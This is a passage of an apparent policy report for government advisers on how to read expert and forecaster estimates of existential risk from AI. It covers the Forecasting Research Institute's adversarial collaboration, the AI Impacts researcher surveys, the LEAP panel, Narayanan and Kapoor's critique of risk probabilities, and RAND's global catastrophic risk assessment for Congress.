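The columns don't add up to 100 because each figure is a separate median. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a bad outcome over the whole period was 30 per cent, and the concerned camp's was 40. In *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), 80,000 Hours wrote that even some sceptics see "a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years". Many readers will take "catastrophe" to mean mass death, although the question also included very low well-being.

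The wider definition accounts for much of the agreement. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned camp's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, the ratio was less than five. Extending the period to a thousand years reduced it to 1.3. Nobody has a record of accurate thousand-year forecasts, so these forecasts are better evidence of what the camps believe than of what will happen.

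The word "skeptic" could also mislead a minister. One member of that camp wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance that AI kills 60 per cent of humanity as they would to a 25 per cent chance. The skeptics' median probability for roughly that event was 1 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the concerned camp.

### Four explanations

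Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the camps simply misunderstood each other, and found moderate evidence that they did not. At the end, each side could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned camp's case omitted its argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The concerned camp did include the sceptics' opposing argument, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

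Different expectations for the years to 2030 explained little of the camps' disagreement, as the low crux scores suggest, while longer-term expectations explained more. The camps disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Officials can't observe most of this in time to help with a decision.

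The last explanation was that the camps see the world differently, beyond the question of AI. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned camp started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the summary thought that anybody who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, so the difference may come from the position rather than the people who hold it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade good forecasters is strong evidence against it. That reply has some force, but these forecasters earned their record mostly on questions that closed within two years.

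The two camps may draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Ten participants said a year of world economic growth above 15 per cent before 2070 would make them more worried about existential catastrophe, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

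### Field's tool and agent camps

Severin Field looked for camps within a larger group instead of recruiting them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* he emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field examined which answers tended to go together. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". People who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. He called these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

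Correlations like these show which beliefs tend to go together, but they don't sort people into two groups, and Field did not report how many respondents held each view. Forty-three per cent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, one from each supposed camp. Yet *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as having identified "two polarized camps" among AI experts. An adviser who relied on that description would report a split that the survey didn't measure.

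Field also asked how well respondents knew certain AI safety ideas. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15 per cent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

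Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his own experiment gives little support for this. His respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other technology, and their views barely changed. A short passage is a weak test, but the institute's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views either. Most of Field's safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme, and a few people who both know the terms and worry about the risk could produce much of the correlation between the two.

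### Eleven a side

Named camps give officials reasons and events to watch, which a median can't provide. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI risk, goes further and sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. An adviser could use such a list to separate disputes that more research might settle from disputes about values.

The serious fault of named camps is false balance. The institute chose to have 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants, and could have done so even if the whole field were split 95 to 5. A minister who hears those numbers will probably think the field is evenly divided. The membership could also mislead, because all of the concerned participants were domain experts and only two of the sceptics were, which makes it look as if nearly all the experts were on the concerned side. In the 2022 tournament, however, some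 AI experts gave lower estimates than the typical superforecaster.

The organisers recruited only people whose estimates were below 1 per cent or above 10 per cent, which left out everyone in between. The median AI expert in the tournament, who put extinction at 3 per cent, would not have qualified for either camp. Neither would the four of the ten invented experts at the start of this report who said 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent. This was a sensible choice for a study of why people disagree, but it means the result cannot show how opinion is spread.

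An adviser can avoid most of the damage by explaining how the organisers picked the camps and by taking any headcount from a broad survey. The individual forecasts are also public, under aliases, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* files, so a brief could show all 22 answers rather than just two medians. These steps don't help with experts whose main worry is something other than extinction. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes asking more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and reports "a very different story" from the headlines about extinction. A researcher who worries mostly about fraud or surveillance might well count as a sceptic in a debate about extinction, and a minister could easily mistake that scepticism for a lack of concern about AI.

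## Surveys of AI researchers and a standing expert panel

A debate between 22 hand-picked people can't show how many researchers hold each view. To estimate that, advisers mostly rely on four surveys of AI researchers run since 2016 by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. These are the main source of the often-repeated claim that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of human extinction from AI. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched an alternative, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions about once a month.

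### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the third AI Impacts survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered $50 for taking part. They had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent.

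Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause this. The second was about a narrower cause, people's inability to control advanced AI systems. The third was the same as the first but covered only the next 100 years.

For a broader question, respondents were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the researchers call high-level machine intelligence. They then divided 100 per cent among long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

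| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

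On the broader question, 38 per cent of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. On the other three questions, the share ranged from 41 to 51 per cent. The 51 per cent figure must be for the question about control, because it is the only one with a median of 10 per cent.

An adviser could therefore use the same 2,704 answers to write, accurately, that the typical researcher puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent, or that over a third of researchers put it at 10 per cent or more. It would be just as accurate to report that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least that much, so dividing the researchers into a hopeful camp and a worried one would misdescribe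 most of them.

The medians also don't show how high many of the answers were. On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Since nobody could answer below zero, about a quarter of respondents must have said 19 per cent or more. By the same reasoning, about a quarter must have said 29 per cent or more on the question about control.

The answers to the first two questions are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control received a higher median than extinction from AI advances of any kind, although the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large and chosen at random, and the gap between the means is bigger than chance would normally produce. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5 per cent, so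 an official who hears only "5 per cent" can't tell whether it refers to the next 100 years or to all time.

### Who replied

Because 85 per cent of the people contacted did not respond, the results could differ a lot from the views of the whole field. Suppose that only 20 per cent of the people who didn't respond would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, compared with 38 per cent of those who did. The share for the whole group would be

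0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 20 ≈ 23 per cent

so "over a third" would become "fewer than a quarter". If half of them would have given such an answer, the share would be 48 per cent.

Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, answers this and other criticisms in a post on the AI Impacts blog (Grace (2025), in *FAQ*). She cites an analysis of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26 per cent. The analysis predicts a rate of about 10 per cent for surveys mailed to more than 20,000 people. So the rate is normal for such a large survey, but other large surveys may be biased too.

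Grace's evidence about who took part is more useful. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people would not have known that the survey included questions about extinction. About 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few sceptics can have left in protest halfway through. Researchers who work on AI safety were probably keener than others to take part, but only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if that tenth had given all the highest answers, removing them would only move the median to about the 45th percentile of the existing answers, which Grace says was still 5 per cent.

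She also looked separately at respondents who had thought about the subject a little or very little. Their median was also 5 per cent. This is good evidence against the claim that worried people produced the headline figure, because people who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to take a survey because of it. It doesn't account for researchers who find the subject silly and delete any email about the future of AI. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited people who declined to take part to explain why. Twelve replied, and two of them gave the likely consequences of such research as one reason.

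Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who responded gave higher estimates of the risk. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, whose authors include Korzekwa, reports that most groups responded at similar rates.

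A survey of an event audience suggests how large selection effects can be. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject answered an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question before hearing the speakers. Their median answer fell in the 40 to 60 per cent band. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap between the two surveys probably comes from who chose to attend.

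### What the answers mean

Small changes in wording changed the dates much more than the extinction figures. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the forecast didn't reach the same odds until 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are about 70 years apart.

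The 2047 date combines answers to two wordings of the same question. Half the respondents named the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and their answers put a 50% chance at 2040, 17 years away. The other half gave a probability for each of several years, and their answers put it at 2057, 34 years away. The researchers weighted both groups equally because they had no evidence about which wording was more accurate. They deserve credit for testing both wordings and reporting the difference, since a survey with one wording would have produced a single date that looked more certain. But the gap between the two dates is a good reason not to plan around 2047 in particular.

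Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question. It links interest in such questions to effective altruism and reports critics' complaint that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Half of the respondents to the 2023 survey saw questions about everyday risks before any mention of extinction. Grace agrees with a narrower criticism, that nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and she says AI researchers often seem more worried about those. A brief that shortens the question to "the risk of extinction" therefore overstates what the respondents said.

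Another possibility is that people write "5 per cent" when they mean something far smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell sharply after people saw the odds of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that a person who meant one in a million would enter 0 or 1, not 5, and that the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher answers than the rest. Her second point is stronger than her first, because the members of the public in the institute's experiment started with a median of 2 per cent, not 0 or 1.

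The respondents are also experts in building AI systems, not in forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that on many questions the answers vary so widely that few can be close to the truth. Grace defends the surveys by arguing that governments can't avoid guessing about the future, because deciding whether to regulate a technology already depends on a guess. She also argues that the surveys disprove a common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. The answers are good evidence that some are worried, even if every probability in them is wrong. She recommends treating the numbers as a reason for more careful analysis rather than acting on the exact figures.

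### The fourth survey

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent. It kept 1,580 after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

The median answer to the first extinction question had doubled, from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

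The headline "Researchers' estimate of extinction risk doubles" would be accurate but misleading, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, and the median can jump from one to the other when only a few of them change their minds. The published figures for 2023 imply that between 44 and 48 per cent of respondents to the three versions gave at least 10 per cent, so a rise of three to seven percentage points was enough to double the median. The lower response rate could account for some of that rise.

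The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for the automation of every occupation moved from 2116 to 2098. These forecasts were more than 18 months old when they were published. An official who wrote in October 2026 that AI researchers "now" put the risk at 10 per cent would be describing views the researchers held before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

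The researchers also think that people at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. Interviews can fill some of this gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of videos with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at the first two, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. But Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the series, found the interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative. Neither the survey nor the interviews can therefore reliably tell an adviser what company researchers as a group think.

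A government can't infer what researchers want it to do from a high estimate of the risk. In the fourth survey, 34 per cent of respondents said faster AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent said slower progress and 29 per cent said the current pace. They agreed more about research, with 72 per cent in favour of giving AI safety higher priority.

They were also more worried about other risks than about extreme ones. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. In UCL's survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. That survey had a response rate of 4 per cent, but the results can both be right, because a researcher may see a one in ten chance of disaster at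 some point and still worry more about fake videos at the next election.

### What gets lost in quotation

The UK government's discussion paper of October 2023 cited the 2022 AI Impacts survey for the likely date of human-level AI, but omitted its median probabilities of extinction or similar disempowerment, which were 5 and 10 per cent depending on the wording. Only 149 and 162 people had answered those two questions, which gave officials some reason to leave the figures out. But they could have included them with that warning, so that readers could compare them with the paper's references to "many experts" on each side.

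GO-Science's range of 2040 to 2068 for human-level AI similarly left out the question about automating every occupation. In both the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys, the date for automating every occupation was more than 60 years later than the date for every task. Including the occupation question would have moved the top of the range well past 2100, and a minister would have seen how much the dates depended on the question's wording.

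Researchers also misreport these surveys. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* says of an AI Impacts survey that "10% answered 2026", as if a tenth of respondents had named that year. The surveys' 10 per cent dates are the years by which the combined forecast reaches a 10 per cent probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls 2047 a median estimate, although the survey's researchers got it by averaging a probability curve for each respondent. Even Grace and colleagues write in one place that up to 51 per cent of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but their chart also includes answers of exactly 10 per cent. Many respondents chose round numbers, so a lot of those counted may have given that answer.

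### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions, so readers can compare the groups. Asking the same people repeatedly also makes it easier to tell a change of opinion from a change in who replied, which is hard with the AI Impacts surveys.

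The institute publishes the spread of its experts' forecasts as well as the median. One of its 2025 questions was how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the most confident quarter of experts gave at least 81 per cent and the least confident quarter gave 30 per cent or less. An official can see from this range that no single figure would represent the panel.

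It also publishes forecasters' reasons. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters expected governments to restrict the release of AI models soon. They thought Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model showed that dangerous capabilities had already arrived, and they pointed to European Union powers due to take effect in August 2026. Others expected restrictions much later, reasoning that companies were already holding back voluntarily and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it. These groups are close to named camps, but they formed from the forecasters' own answers, so nobody had to recruit equal numbers for each side.

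The same page reports that experts saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay about the same. A brief that omitted "if AI progress is rapid" would wrongly present the 25 per cent figure as the experts' overall forecast.

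The panel's median dates for AGI, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves that out.

Forecasters can't easily agree on what would count as "rapid" AI progress, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict what share of its panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched a rapid scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute itself first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. A comment under its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* welcomes the correction.

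The two readings can be very different. One expert might be sure that 23 of every 100 members will choose the rapid scenario and the other 77 a slower one. That expert answers 23 per cent but thinks there is almost no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid. Another might expect the whole panel to agree, with a 23 per cent chance that everyone chooses rapid. That expert also answers 23 per cent, because the expected share is 0.23 × 100 + 0.77 × 0 = 23 per cent. The average alone can't show which expert is more typical.

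### When the whole panel may be wrong

A chart of a panel's answers shows how much its members disagree, but not whether they are all wrong in the same direction. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

The panel's answers about METR's software-task benchmark help to show why. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that AI systems completed 80 per cent of the time took a human expert about 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. But the median expert did not give eight hours even odds until 2030, so each doubling after 2026 would have to take at least two years.

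Experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as shortages of computing power or training data. Medians from two separate questions also may not describe any one person's view. Still, superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected them, even though superforecasters had underestimated AI more badly than the experts in the 2022 tournament.

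The AI Impacts surveys show a similar pattern. Their date for high-level machine intelligence went from 2061 in the first survey to 2060, 2047 and then 2042. If forecasters are using all their evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. Three revisions in the same direction are a reason to suspect that the fourth will be too, although most of the movement came in one year, after the release of ChatGPT. Larger samples don't solve this. The band around the combined forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, and Grace and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean respondents agreed more.

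Raising the risk estimates just because the forecast dates look too late would be a mistake. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the median estimates of extinction risk did not change. Respondents may have thought that the danger doesn't depend much on timing, or they may have given the same round numbers as before without reconsidering them.

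A government can instead work out how wrong the whole group would have to be before its decision changed. The invented £1 billion safeguard discussed earlier is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5 per cent. The 2023 survey's median was 5 per cent, so it would have to be at least ten times too high for the safeguard to be a waste of money. For a more expensive measure that is worth buying only above 4 per cent, a median that was a quarter too high would be enough to change the decision. Officials could reasonably buy the safeguard based on the survey but ask for better evidence before paying for the more expensive measure.

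Officials can plan around the early part of the distribution of forecast dates instead of its middle. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A government that needs several years to train inspectors or pass a law would be better protected against forecasts that prove too late if it worked to the earlier date. It could also ask the institute to print the size and direction of the panel's past errors beside each new chart. The forecast for METR's benchmark at the end of 2026 will soon provide one such error.

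## Advice that gives no probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. Narayanan reviewed the UK's discussion paper, and Kapoor helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Also in 2024, researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, assessed AI for a report that Congress had required by law, and chose not to give a probability.

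Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability has no authority by itself. If they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. A government that restricts what people may do owes the public an explanation, and if it acts on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply that explanation. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would burden particular people and companies because of a speculative risk. They don't object to extinction forecasts made as academic work or to inform private decisions.

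### Three ways to support an estimate

Most risk estimates are inductive, meaning they rest on past cases. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers the insurer uses for comparison, which is good enough for insurance. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has defended the method for events without direct precedent. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a forecaster could estimate the chance of a Greek exit from how often negotiations fail or countries withdraw from international agreements. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps forecasters with their main uncertainties, which are whether developers will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

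A deductive estimate comes from a theory of how the event would happen. Astronomers can make one for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, and make further assumptions about how much computation a brain does. Even if they are right, this only helps estimate when AGI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

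Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The middle half of the superforecasters put it between nearly zero (too low to read off the chart) and 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the forecasters' written reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe people out.

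### Why a track record doesn't help much

Officials often trust a forecaster who can't fully explain an estimate but has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record doesn't justify that trust when the forecast is about extinction, partly because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting something so different. They also argue that the usual ways of scoring forecasts can't identify people who exaggerate the probability of rare events.

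Their example has two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Only about one question in a hundred is affected, and under the squared penalty described earlier, the habit costs the second forecaster an average of

0.01 × (0.01² ÷ 3) ≈ 0.0000003

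per question. Luck moves each score by roughly a million times as much, so it would take on the order of a trillion questions to show which forecaster is better. With a logarithmic score, another common formula, it would take about a hundred million.

These enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions, though. Suppose an organiser asks only about very rare events, and a forecaster gives each one a 1 per cent chance. If those forecasts were right and the events were independent, the chance that none of 300 events would happen would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A run of 300 questions without an event would therefore be fairly good evidence that the forecaster exaggerates. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of error "empirically undetectable". But their point about dissimilar events still holds, because someone who forecasts dam failures and bank collapses accurately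 might have no special skill with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The claim about forecasters fits the tournament poorly, since few of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to superforecasters than to AI experts, because specialists have done worse in earlier research. Tournament results published since then don't support that preference for AI, because the experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI progress.

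They also suspect exaggeration because of how forecasts are scored. They think an unsure forecaster will choose a number near the top of the plausible range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. But they acknowledge in a note that the formula rewards people for reporting the mean of that range. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million should say 0.5 per cent. That looks high beside one in a million, but it is an honest answer and the right one to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

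### False authority, and what to do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what happens when the number reaches a government. Experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then interpret just as vaguely. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent, which bewildered experts. A policymaker who uses the number in a calculation may do worse. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 per cent risk seems to justify halting AI development, and the case for halting it would then rest entirely on somebody's guess.

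Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, respond faster to new evidence, and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Forecasts can help with nearer events, such as benchmark results and economic effects, where forecasters can build a record, but a forecast about a badly chosen milestone is not useful. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but defined parity by graduate exams in three subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

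Better testing and stronger computer security are probably worth having at any level of risk. But some expensive measures make sense only if the risk is fairly high, so it is hard to advise on them without giving a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this difficulty by claiming that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, a claim they left for a later essay to defend. If that were true, governments could reject restrictions without knowing how large the risk is.

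### Replies to the argument

A reader who commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader accepted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, so they examine only why estimates might be too high. Placing the burden there is a defensible political principle, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

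Katja Grace's point that governments can't avoid guessing about the future leads to a similar objection. A minister who rejects a restriction has in effect judged the risk too small to justify it, even if nobody wrote down a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a rough figure in mind. They wrote that Khan's 15 per cent was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their upper limit for a techno-optimist estimate at around 0.015 per cent.

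The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), accused the essay of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and can be given without a record of similar events. This reply is weaker than it sounds because Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can give probabilities for unique events, but object to governments relying on these particular estimates.

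*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* addresses the lack of past cases more directly. It calls the problem "surmountable" because forecasters can use near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models, and trends such as advances in AI. The estimates also don't have to be accurate, since it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. This is the reasoning behind the £1 billion safeguard discussed earlier, and it works well when every serious estimate falls on the same side of the threshold. A minister most needs to know whom to believe when the estimates fall on opposite sides, as the tournament's two medians for extinction did.

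The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that trends can help much. Extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to today's systems, and people are worried about future ones.

A few weeks after the essay appeared, Molly Hickman, writing in her own name, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique, long-run events can be useful for policy. According to a summary posted with the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, she thinks that they make people accountable, because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they work well alongside scenarios and forecasts in words. She disclosed that she is a product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting site, but her argument doesn't depend on that.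 If someone said in 2022 that an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was 2 per cent likely, others can show that the result was a bad surprise for that person, whereas someone who called it "a distant prospect" can argue about what that meant. This kind of accountability works much better for forecasts of progress than for forecasts of extinction, so Hickman and her opponents may disagree less than their titles suggest.

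Removing the numbers also leaves officials with words such as GO-Science's "highly unlikely", which readers interpret in very different ways. Khan's remark shows that people can misjudge numbers too, but experts noticed the mismatch only because she gave a figure. If she had simply called herself an optimist, they would probably have assumed she agreed with them.

A briefing without numbers may also favour whoever speaks most forcefully. Members of Congress who heard Geoffrey Hinton say "maybe a year" and then a colleague call the danger science fiction would have little to compare except the speakers' reputations and manner. Numbers only partly solve this, because a forceful speaker can also give an extreme number.

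Another comment under the essay raised a problem that none of these replies deals with. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and a government can then decide whether deflection is worth paying for. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as a normal part of making a product people will buy. A forecaster who says 3 per cent has already assumed some safety work and regulation. An official who doesn't know how much can't tell what further work or regulation would achieve.

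### RAND's assessment for Congress

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress every ten years on dangers that could set back or end human civilisation. The report must include numerical expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. For individual threats, the law requires such estimates only "where reasonably feasible and credible". It makes no such exception for the combined estimate, though the secretary must also explain the assessment's limitations.

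The department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave the analysis to a research centre that RAND runs. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards. Its list of tasks includes the estimates for each threat but not the combined estimate, and its summary has no combined figure. The legal duty is the secretary's, so the department may not have asked RAND for the combined estimate.

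| Hazard | Likelihood in the summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Clear geological record, with gaps |
| Asteroid or comet | One impact with global effects in about 10 million years | Past impacts and astronomical observations |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so |
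| Pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

An official can compare the risks in the first two rows. Over the 30 years that Congress asked about, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2 per cent and the chance of a large impact is about 0.0003 per cent, so a supereruption is several hundred times more likely. The row for AI has no figure to compare with these.

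Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not making probabilities their main product. First, the evidence is thin for many of the hazards, especially AI, which is entirely new, so they would have had low confidence in an estimate from any source. They thought even structured expert elicitation would probably be inadequate. Second, the hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, what people could do, and how good the evidence is.

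This method works well in parts of the AI chapter. Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. For example, a faulty AI system might report incoming enemy missiles, and a nation's leader might order a nuclear response. An official who reads that doesn't need a probability to see that it is worthwhile to intervene by keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions and checking warnings independently. The chapter does the same for engineered viruses, trading software and power grids.

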